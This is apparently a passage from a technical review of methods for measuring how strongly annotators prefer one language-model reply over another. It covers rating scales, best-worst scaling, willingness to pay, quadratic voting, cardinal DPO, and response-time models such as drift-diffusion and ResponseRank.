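The theorem of Whitfill and Slocum outlined earlier assumes that annotators make no errors. Suppose a developer has preferences between whole models, and these satisfy the usual conditions for lottery utility (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). A training method receives any number of records, each showing which of two replies to a prompt the developer prefers. It must then choose from a set of feasible models, meaning those the developer could build. The theorem states that no method can guarantee, for every such preference and every feasible set, that it will choose a model the developer likes at least as much as all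 the others in the set.

The proof uses two prompts, a question about ibuprofen and a request for a limerick, and only two feasible models. Model M gives the better answer about ibuprofen, model N writes the better limerick, and they are otherwise identical.

One developer values the improvement in the ibuprofen answer at 10 and the improvement in the limerick at 1, and so prefers M. A second developer's utilities are one-tenth of the first's for every ibuprofen reply and ten times the first's for every limerick. This developer values the ibuprofen improvement at 1 and the limerick improvement at 10, and so prefers N.

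Multiplying or dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the replies to a prompt, so the two developers' datasets are identical. Any method must then choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong one. (Tossing a coin would give each of them the wrong model half the time.)

The construction shows more than the theorem states because it also keeps the ratios between gaps within each prompt the same. So even a perfect measure of strength for every prompt wouldn't be enough unless all the prompts shared a common unit.

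A similar proof works for a single prompt, because two developers can rank the three ibuprofen replies in the same order and still disagree about whether a 5% risk of the dangerous reply is worth taking.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so a method could still choose correctly for most developers. It also matters only when there are trade-offs between prompts. If one feasible model gives the best reply to every prompt, the order of the replies is enough to identify it. The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so the difficulty would remain even if all users wanted the same thing.

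Developers can avoid the theorem by weighting the prompts, for example by counting every medical comparison ten times, because the weights supply information about strength that the comparisons lack. One weight per prompt would be enough if the ratios between gaps were already right within each prompt, but error-free picks don't provide those ratios. A weight of 10 on a medical prompt applies equally to a pair that differs by a dangerous error and a pair that differs by a comma.

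A more serious objection is that real annotators make errors, and these errors may restore the missing information. Suppose the developers labelled the data themselves and followed the Bradley-Terry formula with the same s on every prompt. The first would pick the better ibuprofen answer almost every time, and the second only 73% of the time. Their datasets would differ, so the proof would fail.

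However, s may vary from prompt to prompt. If we divide both a person's utilities for ibuprofen replies and their typical error on those replies by 10, every win rate stays the same. We can't tell apart two developers who differ in this way, however much data we collect, so the proof applies again. Noise therefore helps only if we know how the size of people's errors varies between prompts, which we can't learn from win rates alone. In practice, developers also hire other people to label the data, and those people's mistakes probably depend on how hard the replies are to judge rather than on which prompts the developer cares about. When Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators what they would pay for better replies, the amounts didn't match what Bradley-Terry implies.

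### Three explanations for an even split

Datasets usually pool picks from many people, so the win rate depends on how annotators differ as well as on the errors each one makes. Suppose 73% of people always pick A and 27% always pick B. The Bradley-Terry gap is about 1, but it measures how many people pick each option, not how strongly anyone prefers their choice.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, explain that if A beats B exactly half the time, the score gap is zero, but the win rate alone doesn't reveal which of at least three situations produced it. Annotators may form a definite preference each time, but one that changes from one occasion to the next. Half of them may always prefer A and half always prefer B. Or nobody may have a preference, and they choose at random because the form requires an answer.

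| | Random answering | Lasting split | Hidden ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's win rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same annotator gives the same answer twice | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Annotators choose "no preference" if allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A developer would want to respond differently in each case. If people answer randomly, it makes sense to average over more picks. If they have a lasting disagreement, the model might give different replies to different users. If the picks hide ties, either reply may do, or the model could ask what the user wants. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based on ordinary forced choices can reliably tell such cases apart, however many picks the developer collects.

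Two changes to how developers collect data would help. One is to put the same question to the same annotator twice. Let Y be +1 if the annotator picks A and −1 if they pick B, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two answers. Each annotator has an average answer, m, which is what we would get by asking them the question over and over. The amount of lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across annotators. Saravanan and colleagues show that

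τ = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − (E[Y])²,

where E means the average over annotators. If an annotator's two answers are independent of each other, their product is m² on average. Averaging over annotators gives E[m²], and subtracting the square of the overall average leaves the variance of m.

Suppose 100 annotators answer twice, with picks evenly divided between A and B, and 80 of them give the same answer both times. The product Y₁Y₂ is +1 for those 80 and −1 for the other 20, so it averages 0.6. The overall average answer is 0, so τ is 0.6, compared with 0 for purely random answering and 1 for a complete split. We could also calculate τ from two rates of disagreement. Two different annotators disagree 50% of the time, and the same annotator gives two different answers 20% of the time. The difference between these rates is 0.3 here, and it is always half of τ.

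As the table shows, repeated questions can't distinguish random answering from hidden ties. To tell them apart, the developer has to let annotators abstain. The share who abstain is the share of hidden ties, though it may also include people who refuse to answer or find the replies impossible to compare. Separating all three cases requires both repeated questions and the option to abstain. Collecting more picks from different people, as *Artificial Hivemind* did, doesn't replace asking the same person again.

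The covariance formula depends on the two answers being independent. Someone who remembers their first answer and wants to be consistent will look like someone with a lasting preference, so the formula will overestimate the split. Saravanan and colleagues also assume that people who are forced to break a tie choose each reply equally often. If they tend to pick the longer reply instead, ties will shift the win rate too.

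The experiments used only synthetic data, generated from the same assumptions as the proofs. With 512 ordinary picks per question, a rule based on those picks alone distinguished the three cases about as well as guessing. Adding up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an option to abstain let it identify all three reliably. This confirms that the method works if the assumptions are true, but it doesn't show that they hold for real annotators.

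The method could also require a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues' bound requires about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 ordinary picks to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimate of τ for one question is within 0.1 of the truth. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice, but most datasets have only one pick per question. The researchers suggest collecting repeats for a small subset of the data. Even there, a high τ would show that people's preferences are stable, but not that they are strong, since an annotator might reject the same typo every time even though it hardly matters.

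## Asking people how strongly they prefer

A developer who can't infer strength of preference from people's choices could ask for it. Annotators will say that one reply is "much better" than another, or give it 9 out of 10. But they usually lose nothing by exaggerating, and different people use the same words and numbers for different strengths of preference. Survey researchers and economists have tried to deal with these problems by showing options side by side, asking people to pay, or giving them a limited number of votes.

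### Rating scales

With a rating scale, a person gives each reply a mark, and the developer uses the difference between two marks to measure how strongly the person prefers one reply to the other. The best-known version is the Likert scale, introduced by the psychologist Rensis Likert in 1932, which typically runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Marks from different people are often not comparable because people use the scale differently. One annotator's 7 may be another's 8, and some people avoid the ends of the scale.

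In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers rate how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, from −4 to 4. When workers rated 180 of the terms again, minutes or days later, they gave a different rating in 37% of cases, and those ratings changed by 1.27 points on average. Such errors affect the difference between two ratings more than a single rating, because the difference contains the errors of both.

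A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. *Simple Surveys* (2019) found that people tended to choose moderate values on both 5-point and 100-point scales, perhaps to hedge and leave room for later items. According to *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), repeated 0-to-100 judgements are more work, and people may round their answers or anchor on an earlier number. The paper also cites older psychology research showing that people weigh features differently when they choose than when they assign numbers. Someone may therefore choose one reply but score the other higher.

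### Graded comparisons

Annotators can instead see both replies together and grade the difference. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) gave an AI judge a typical list of answers: the first output is significantly or slightly better, the two are about the same, or the second is slightly or significantly better. Because annotators compare the replies with each other, they don't have to remember what a 7 meant an hour ago.

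If an annotator uses the grades consistently, every "significantly better" marks a stronger preference than every "slightly better", but the grades don't show how much stronger. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, a 5 on a five-point scale doesn't stand for five times as much as a 1. A developer who codes "slightly" as 1 and "significantly" as 2 has decided, without asking the annotators, that three slight improvements outweigh one significant one.

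The top grade also has no upper limit, which causes what survey researchers call a ceiling effect. An annotator would probably call the short ibuprofen reply B "significantly better" than the dangerous reply C whether C scored −3 or −99.

### Best and worst of four

In best-worst scaling, the annotator looks at several items, usually four, and names the best and the worst. These two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, since the best beats the other three and the worst loses to the two in the middle as well. Only the order of the middle two remains unknown. Each item appears in several groups, and its score is

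(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

An item that appears eight times, and is chosen as best five times and worst once, scores (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 best-worst comparisons to grade sentences by how intense their praise was.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale, collecting the same number of annotations for each. They split the annotations in half at random, ranked the terms from each half and checked how well the two rankings matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many annotations. The difference was largest for positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

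This is good evidence that best-worst choices give a more reliable ranking, but the gaps between scores may still not show how much better one reply is than another. If reply A is best in every group and C is worst in every group, they score 1 and −1 whether C is slightly poor or could get someone killed. The method would measure strength better if annotators compared improvements instead of replies. A developer could show them four pairs of replies, each pair answering a different prompt, and ask in which pair the improvement from the worse reply to the better one matters most and in which it matters least. That would at least rank the gaps across prompts.

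### What people would pay

Money gives a common unit for comparing strength of preference across prompts, and people who really have to pay have a reason not to exaggerate. A person's willingness to pay is the highest price at which they would still buy something. At that price, they don't mind whether they buy it or keep the money.

Charging people what they bid would encourage them to bid too low. Economists avoid this by separating the bid from the price. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes one way to do this, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. The buyer names an amount, and the seller then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the amount, the buyer must buy at that price. Otherwise there is no sale.

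Suppose a better reply is worth $4 to someone. If they say $6 and the price turns out to be $5, they pay $5 for something worth $4 to them. If they say $2 and the price turns out to be $3, they miss a purchase that would have left them $1 better off. Saying $4 avoids both mistakes. A Vickrey auction works similarly, because the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Most surveys collect no money, so people can name sums they would never spend. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies that measured both stated and real willingness to pay for consumer goods, and found that the stated amounts averaged 21% higher. Asking directly was more accurate than inferring the amounts from choices among products with different prices and features, although marketing textbooks often recommend the indirect method. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a systematic review of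 159 comparisons from 50 papers, found a much larger gap, with hypothetical amounts averaging 3.2 times the real ones.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people exaggerate more for expensive products. This matters here because it changes the ratios between amounts, which would stay the same if everyone overstated every amount by 21%. If someone reports a $1 improvement as $1.10 and a $10 improvement as $15, the ratio rises from 10 to almost 14. Nobody knows whether the same thing happens with replies from a language model, which annotators don't usually buy one at a time and which, in this case, answer somebody else's question.

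### A fixed budget of votes

One way to discourage exaggeration without using money is to give each person 100 points to divide among several issues. Points given to one issue can't go to the others. But in a simple points system, someone who wants to influence the outcome as much as possible may put all their points on the issue they care about most. Their points then show which issue that is, but nothing about their preferences on the rest.

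Quadratic voting changes the price. A person who casts n votes for or against an option pays n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, write the budget rule as n₁² + n₂² + … ≤ B, where B is the number of credits. Here is how an annotator with 100 credits might divide them among four improvements to a model:

| Improvement | How much it matters to the annotator | Votes | Credits spent | Price of one more vote |
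|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting dangerous ibuprofen advice | 4 | 8 | 64 | 17 |
| Fixing a bug in a program | 2 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| Correcting a date in an essay | 2 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| Improving a limerick | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The votes are proportional to how much each improvement matters. This allocation gives the highest total benefit if each vote helps its improvement by the same amount, so that the benefit is the sum of votes times importance. The allocation in the table gives 32 + 8 + 8 + 2 = 50. Moving votes away from the ibuprofen advice, to get 7, 5, 4 and 3, uses 99 credits and gives only 49.

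In general, a person does best when the last credit spent on each option brings the same benefit, because otherwise they could gain by moving credits between options. When they already have n votes on an option, another vote costs roughly 2n credits, so a credit brings about v / (2n) of benefit, where v is the option's importance. This is equal across options when n is proportional to v. If every vote cost one credit, a credit would bring a benefit of v however many votes the option already had, so the person should put all 100 credits on the most important option, the ibuprofen advice.

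The argument applies to votes that affect a decision. In a survey, the credits are imaginary and the votes usually decide nothing, so people have no strict incentive to vote as it describes. Researchers hope that having a limited number of credits will still make people think about trade-offs.

Rounding can distort the answers too. With 100 credits and whole votes, the largest possible ratio between two options that both get votes is 9 to 1, so an annotator can't report that one matters 100 times as much as another. A budget also makes everyone's total roughly equal. Someone who cares strongly about ten issues and someone who cares mildly about the same ten would both cast about three votes on each. Similarly, if a developer gave annotators 100 credits for each batch of ten prompts, a batch of medical questions would receive about as many votes as a batch of limericks. Mixing the two in every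 batch would let annotators give more votes to the prompts they care more about.

### Which answers predict what people do

Nobody can observe strength of preference directly, so researchers test ways of asking about it by checking whether people with high scores later act on their preferences. The best evidence comes from political surveys, where many people choose the top of a Likert scale, so their answers don't distinguish strong preferences from even stronger ones.

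Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, asked about 3,200 registered American voters for their opinions on ten policy proposals. They randomly assigned people to a seven-point Likert scale, a quadratic survey with 100 credits, or both. On the Likert scale, 42% of answers were at one end or the other. Among people who completed both surveys, 13.1% gave the strongest Likert answer on at least eight of the ten proposals, while 7.2% cast three or more votes on each of at least eight in the quadratic survey.

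The survey then asked which issues people wanted more information about so that they could take action. People who were "very strongly in favor" of a proposal on the Likert scale asked for information about it 42% of the time. The quadratic survey separated such supporters further, since those who cast three votes were less likely to ask than those who cast four, five or more. Asking took very little effort, though, because people only had to tick a box.

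Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, ran a more demanding test with 3,551 American adults in October 2018. They randomly assigned each person to one of three methods for giving opinions on ten policies:

- a seven-point Likert scale;
- the same scale followed by a question about how personally important the issue was, with the two answers multiplied together;
- a quadratic survey with 100 credits.

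Respondents then had a chance to win $100 in a lottery and could pledge part of the prize to an advocacy group for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered again. This time they could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could reduce a gift to another participant after learning which causes that person had supported.

Cavaillé and colleagues compared how much behaviour changed from the bottom of each scale to the top. For donations on gun control, the change was 0.59 standard deviations (about $20) larger with quadratic votes than with the Likert scale. For donations on immigration, it was 0.37 standard deviations (about $11) larger. Adding the importance question to the Likert scale raised the change by only about 0.2 standard deviations in each case. These figures come from a version of the analysis that accounts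 for how a budget links a person's votes on different issues.

The later results were less clear. Quadratic votes did much better than the Likert scale at predicting the length of letters about abortion, but there was almost no difference for the minimum wage. Taking the later tasks together, the researchers couldn't rule out that quadratic votes and the Likert scale with an importance question were equally good.

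Comparing the scales from end to end is also a problem, because many people choose the ends of a Likert scale but few cast seven votes on one issue, so a person at the top of the quadratic scale is more unusual. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between answers and behaviour, multiplied by the spread of the behaviour and divided by the spread of the answers. If one method halves the spread of the answers and leaves the correlation unchanged, the slope doubles. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that noise rose along with the signal, leaving the ratio between them fairly stable. Quadratic votes therefore separate people who care intensely from those who merely agree, but they may not predict an average person's behaviour much better than Likert answers do.

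Another check is whether answers reflect personal stakes. On the Likert scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women and men, so the scale could hardly distinguish women, who had the most to gain, from men. In the quadratic survey, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay. Votes for parental leave followed a similar pattern among people who had just had a child or planned to have one.

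Quadratic voting may need both its budget and its quadratic price to measure preferences better than a Likert scale. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *I Can Show What I Really Like*, ran two randomized experiments, one on public spending and one on the experience of watching videos, and compared people's answers with the donations they would make from a $35 lottery prize. Answers given by quadratic voting matched the donations better than Likert answers did, provided the budget was large enough. In a follow-up experiment, which the Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022) describes as preliminary, neither a budget with a constant price per vote nor quadratic prices without a budget did significantly better than the Likert scale. However, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none.

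Quadratic surveys take more effort to answer. Quarfoot and colleagues' respondents spent 132 seconds voting, compared with 102 on the Likert scale, and changed their answers about five times instead of once. Some of the extra effort may have gone into using up credits. Unexpectedly few people cast zero votes on an issue, perhaps because they spent leftover credits on proposals they had no view about. In Cavaillé and colleagues' survey, 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic version, compared with 1% for the other versions.

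The effort grows with the number of options, and an annotator may have to judge thousands of pairs. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tested surveys with 6 and 24 options on 41 people, and found that sorting the options into rough groups before voting led people to spend longer on each option. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work try fixed budgets, among other methods, but their own experiments used stated willingness to pay.

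### Putting a price on better replies

Whitfill and Slocum's dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgements of pairs of replies. The prompts and replies came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, and from an earlier dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, ranked the two replies and entered the most they would be willing to pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. They never actually paid for a reply. They earned about $15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with one another.

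The labelers reported that each item took roughly 6 to 10% longer when they named a price than when they just picked a winner. That is worth the extra time if the numbers are informative. One randomly chosen example with a high value, 6.34, paired a full answer about data structures with a reply containing only a spreadsheet error message. An example with a low value, 0.13, paired two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

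Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's answers by that labeler's standard deviation, so these values aren't in dollars. This prevents someone who names large sums from dominating the data, but it also erases any real difference in how much labelers care and can remove the common unit that money was supposed to provide. Suppose one labeler receives only medical prompts and typically offers $20, while another receives only limericks and typically offers $2. After rescaling, a typical medical improvement and a typical limerick improvement will count the same. Because all prompts need the same unit, rescaling each labeler separately is safe only if all labelers see a similar mix of prompts.

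The dataset also combines two kinds of question, with some labelers answering in money and others in multiples of a reference improvement worth 1. Each training example has only one labeler's value, so a developer can't average out individual errors. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

To train on these values, Whitfill and Slocum changed the DPO loss. If w is the value a labeler put on getting the better reply, the new loss is

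loss = (β log[π(better) / π₀(better)] − β log[π(worse) / π₀(worse)] − w)².

The method is called cardinal DPO, or CDPO. The first two terms are the score gap that the policy implies, and training moves this gap toward w. Unlike ordinary DPO, CDPO stops widening the gap when it reaches w, and narrows it if it exceeds w.

The new loss also changes how strongly each pair affects training. At the start, every gap is zero, and the slope of the DPO loss is 0.5 for every pair. The slope of the squared loss is 2w, which would be 12.7 for the data-structures pair and 0.26 for the nuclear-family pair, a difference of almost 50 times. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model trained with squared error would lead to the best feasible model, given enough data on every prompt and reply. The proof assumes that the stated values are the true ones and that each extra dollar is worth the same, so it can't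 show whether people's actual answers are good enough.

Whitfill and Slocum offer two pieces of evidence that the labelers' values are more than noise. The first is that, on held-out pairs, the gaps CDPO learned matched those values with 56% lower squared error than the gaps from ordinary DPO. Training on pure noise shouldn't have helped. Some advantage was likely, however, because CDPO is trained to minimize this same error for the same five people.

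They also found that the values were more tightly bunched than in a logistic distribution, which they treat as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This is less convincing, because the logistic curve in that model describes errors in judging a single pair, and the model doesn't restrict how the gaps vary across thousands of different pairs.

### Three tests of training on prices

Whitfill and Slocum first tested whether prices help to choose between whole models. They set up pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model they preferred overall. The labelers also picked the better reply to each prompt and named a price for it. DPO and CDPO then used those answers to weight the two models in a mixture. A method was right if it gave more weight to a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other.

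CDPO was right in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which CDPO got 44 right and DPO 16. These add up to more than 48 because both were right when a labeler was indifferent. This result is the most direct evidence that stated prices contain useful information about trade-offs between prompts.

However, a labeler who has priced three improvements can add up the prices before choosing a model, which would make the two kinds of answer agree more. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one after seeing promising results, so the size of the advantage may be partly due to luck.

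For the second test, they replaced people with a reward model that supplied the "true" score of every reply. DPO trained only on which reply had scored higher, while CDPO trained on the exact difference in score. Both methods were used to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the public dataset UltraFeedback. CDPO increased reward over the original model by about 50% more than DPO did. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The two were about equally accurate on pairs with a small difference in score, but CDPO was more accurate on pairs with a large difference.

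Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would still be better even if developers could collect only a tenth as much data for it, though the comparison of training steps supports a figure closer to a seventh. The scores contained no human error, and the evaluation used the same kind of score as the training. The test therefore shows how valuable accurate information about strength would be, but not whether people can provide it.

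The third test used the labelers' real answers and the same training recipe:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the labeler's preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

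Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model, rated each difference for importance and classified it as one of substance or style. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts on which an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of a stronger model.

CDPO gains on substance and loses on style, as one would hope if it gives priority to important improvements. But both methods score low. Random guessing would favour the preferred reply 50% of the time, so neither method learned much about which reply the labelers preferred, and both did worse than chance on differences of substance. The style result could also come from a tiny sample, since 66.7% and 55.6% match 6 and 5 out of 9. Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for this test.

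The results also depended heavily on β, which controls how far the policy moves from its starting point. At β = 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred reply 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At β = 0.25, both did so only 34% of the time. CDPO did better on the weighted measures at every setting, which makes its advantage more credible. But a training setup that can fall so far below chance is a poor basis for estimating the size of that advantage.

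The rise on Arena-Hard is about 55% in relative terms, but the better model still lost or tied about 94% of its comparisons. The two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other on three tests with objective answers, which covered truthfulness, general knowledge and exam questions. Whitfill and Slocum expected this, since the training was meant to change the model's priorities, not teach it new facts. These labelers had no particular reason to exaggerate, so the experiment can't show how people would answer if they knew that larger numbers would give them more influence over the model.

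## Inferring strength from response times and annotator agreement

Developers can also get evidence of preference strength without asking for it, by looking at how long annotators take to choose and how often they agree with one another. Response times are easy to record, and annotators who don't know that speed matters have no reason to exaggerate.

### Why strong preferences are quick

People decide faster when two options are further apart in value. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites evidence from people judging which of two numbers is larger, choosing their favourite colours, and deciding between gambles or between money now and money later. This pattern looks odd to an economist because it means people spend the most time on the decisions where they have the least at stake. The likely reason is that people have to work out which option is better, which takes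 longer when the values are close.

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes how this could work. While someone compares replies A and B, evidence builds up from zero. It moves up and down at random, but it also drifts toward the better reply at a rate v, the difference in utility between the two. The person picks A when the evidence reaches an upper boundary, b, and picks B when it reaches −b. If v is large, the drift takes the evidence to a boundary quickly. If v is close to zero, only chance can take it there, which is slower. A more cautious person has a higher b and waits for more evidence. The model gives

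P(A beats B) = σ(2bv)

mean time = (b / v) × tanh(bv),

where tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1 is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. (When v is zero, the mean time is b².) The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2bv, so Bradley-Terry is what remains of the drift-diffusion model if we ignore the times. Here are some values for b = 1, if one unit of time is ten seconds:

| Utility gap, v | A's win rate | Mean time |
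|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 0.5 | 73% | 9.2 seconds |
| 1 | 88% | 7.6 seconds |
| 2.5 | 99.3% | 3.9 seconds |
| 5 | 99.995% | 2.0 seconds |

The last two pairs have almost the same win rate, although one gap is twice the other. If a developer collected 25 picks on each pair, A would probably win all 50. But picks on the pair with the smaller gap take about twice as long on average, so 25 timed picks on each would nearly always distinguish the two pairs. At the top of the table, going from a gap of 0 to 0.5 raises the win rate by 23 percentage points but shortens the mean time by only 8%. Times are therefore most useful for strong preferences, where picks are least informative.

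We can also get the ratio between the gaps. If a pick of A counts as +1 and a pick of B as −1, the average pick is tanh(bv). Dividing this by the mean response time gives v / b, so if two pairs have the same boundary, the ratio of their v / b values equals the ratio of their gaps. Li and others built a learning method on this, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it needs many repetitions of the same question.

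### Recovering preferences from noisy choices

Response times can also correct errors about which option is better. Suppose someone finds A better by 1 point on 60% of occasions and B better by 4 points on the other 40%. A wins 60% of the time, but B is better by 1 point on average (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain that without an assumption about the distribution of such variation, nobody can infer from win rates even which option a person prefers. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the distribution is symmetric, which nobody can check from picks alone.

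Their solution assumes only that people choose faster when the gap they perceive at that moment is larger. In the example, the picks of B would then be the fast ones. They prove that a person likes A at least as much as B if the following is true for every time limit t:

share of all picks that went to A within t ≥ share of all picks that went to B within t.

The picks made within t are those where the perceived gap was larger than some size, d. The condition therefore means that for every d, gaps larger than d favour A at least as often as they favour B. Adding up A's lead over all values of d gives the average gap, so the average can't favour B. The example doesn't meet the condition, because B leads among the fast picks.

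The test has little downside even if the usual assumption is correct. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the option the person really prefers will pass the test whenever the variation is symmetric or the drift-diffusion model generated the data.

If the variation is symmetric, we can also use response times to tell which of two gaps is larger. Suppose A beats B in 80 of 100 trials. Take the 20 fastest picks of A, as many as B won, and call the slowest of their times the cut-off. If the average gap is m, B wins when the perceived gap is more than m below average. By symmetry, the perceived gap is more than m above average, and so larger than 2m, equally often, and these trials are the 20 fastest picks of A. The cut-off is therefore how long the person takes when the perceived gap is 2m, so a shorter cut-off means a larger m. Mean and median times don't have this property. The number of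 picks used depends on the pair. If A beat C in 90 of 100 trials, we would use the ten fastest picks of A.

This requires many timed choices for each pair. The choices could come from different people, but then the result describes the average person, and it holds only if everyone takes the same time to choose when their preferences are equally strong. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times in this way to compare the preferences of groups in surveys.

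### The average preference of anonymous annotators

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of a population's average preference even when every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. Each annotator has their own v, but all share the same b.

Suppose that b = 1 and that 70% of annotators mildly prefer A (v = 0.5) while 30% strongly prefer B (v = −2.5). The average v is −0.4, which favors B. But annotators pick A 51% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model would give A a slightly higher score. The problem is visible in the response times, because picks of A take 9.2 seconds on average and picks of B take 6.0. If everyone had the same v, the two averages would be equal, as *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) proves for a drift-diffusion process that starts midway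 between its boundaries.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight, w(t), for a pick that took time t. Picks of A count as +w(t) and picks of B as −w(t). With b = 1 and the same unit of time as before, the weight is 4.0 for a pick made in two seconds, 1.5 for four seconds, and 0.16 for ten. They prove that the expected value of these weighted picks equals the average v, however preferences vary across the population. Picks alone can't determine the average v, even with unlimited data. When b is unknown, picks don't even determine the scale of v, because only the product of b and v affects a person's choice.

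The weights depend on the boundary b, which the researchers estimate from how rare very fast answers are. Even someone with a strong preference needs some time to reach the boundary, and a higher boundary makes very fast answers rarer. With enough data, the estimates of b and of the average approach their true values.

In simulations, the error of this method kept shrinking as data increased, while the error of the Bradley-Terry model levelled off. The researchers also used real data from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, then tried to recover the direction of that average from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method was off by about 4 degrees and the Bradley-Terry model by 6 or 7. The improvement is real but small. The researchers didn't test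 the method on language-model data, where annotators read two long replies, a much harder task than reading two numbers.

### ResponseRank

In their method, ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues make a much weaker assumption about response times, only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences among comparisons made in similar conditions, for example by the same annotator.

The first step sorts the comparisons into groups within which the times can be compared. Suppose one annotator judged three pairs in 4, 9 and 15 seconds. The second step ranks these comparisons from fastest to slowest and discards the times, so an interruption that turned 15 seconds into 15 minutes would make no difference. The third step adds an anchor with a fixed score of 0 to the bottom of the ranking. Finally, the reward model learns scores that make this ranking probable, with each comparison ranked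 by the winner's score minus the loser's.

The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items by filling the places from the top. If the gaps are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the first comparison takes first place with probability

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1),

where the 1 is exp(0), for the anchor. We then remove that comparison and do the same for second and third place, and multiply the three probabilities. If the gaps are 2, 1 and 0.5, the annotator's ranking has a probability of 18%. If they are 0.5, 1 and 2, so that the slowest pick has the largest gap, the probability is only 2.8%. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases, because it contains the same three gaps. ResponseRank therefore learns from the order of the times as well as from the picks.

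The anchor keeps the direction of each preference in the loss. If the reward model scored the loser above the winner, the gap would be negative, and the comparison would probably rank below the anchor. In a group with one comparison, the probability of the ranking is exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1), which is σ(s), so the method reduces to Bradley-Terry. Developers can therefore mix timed and untimed comparisons by giving each untimed one its own group.

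### Measuring whether a model has learned the gaps

To test whether a reward model has learned strength, Kaufmann and colleagues define the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). Draw two items X and X′ at random. If u is the true utility and û the learned score, then

PDC = correlation between |u(X) − u(X′)| and |û(X) − û(X′)|.

A PDC of 1 means that the learned gaps are proportional to the true ones, apart from a possible constant, and a PDC of 0 means that the two are uncorrelated. Multiplying the scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the PDC.

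In the ibuprofen example, the true utilities 2, 1 and −3 have gaps of 1 (A and B), 5 (A and C) and 4 (B and C). A model that gave the replies scores of 10, 1 and 0 would put them in the right order, but its gaps would be 9, 10 and 1, so its PDC over these three pairs would be −0.18. A model with scores of −2, −1 and 3 would have a PDC of 1 despite getting every preference backwards. The PDC is therefore useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. It also requires the true utilities, which are unknown for real annotators.

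### Tests with simulated signals

The first tests used simulated picks and response times. Each of the 100 trials had only 50 training comparisons, divided among five groups that worked at different speeds. The simulations generated data in three ways: with no errors or noise, with Bradley-Terry errors and noisy times, or with the drift-diffusion model. In the last two, about 8% of picks were wrong.

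| Average PDC | No noise | Bradley-Terry errors | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no times | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| ResponseRank | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
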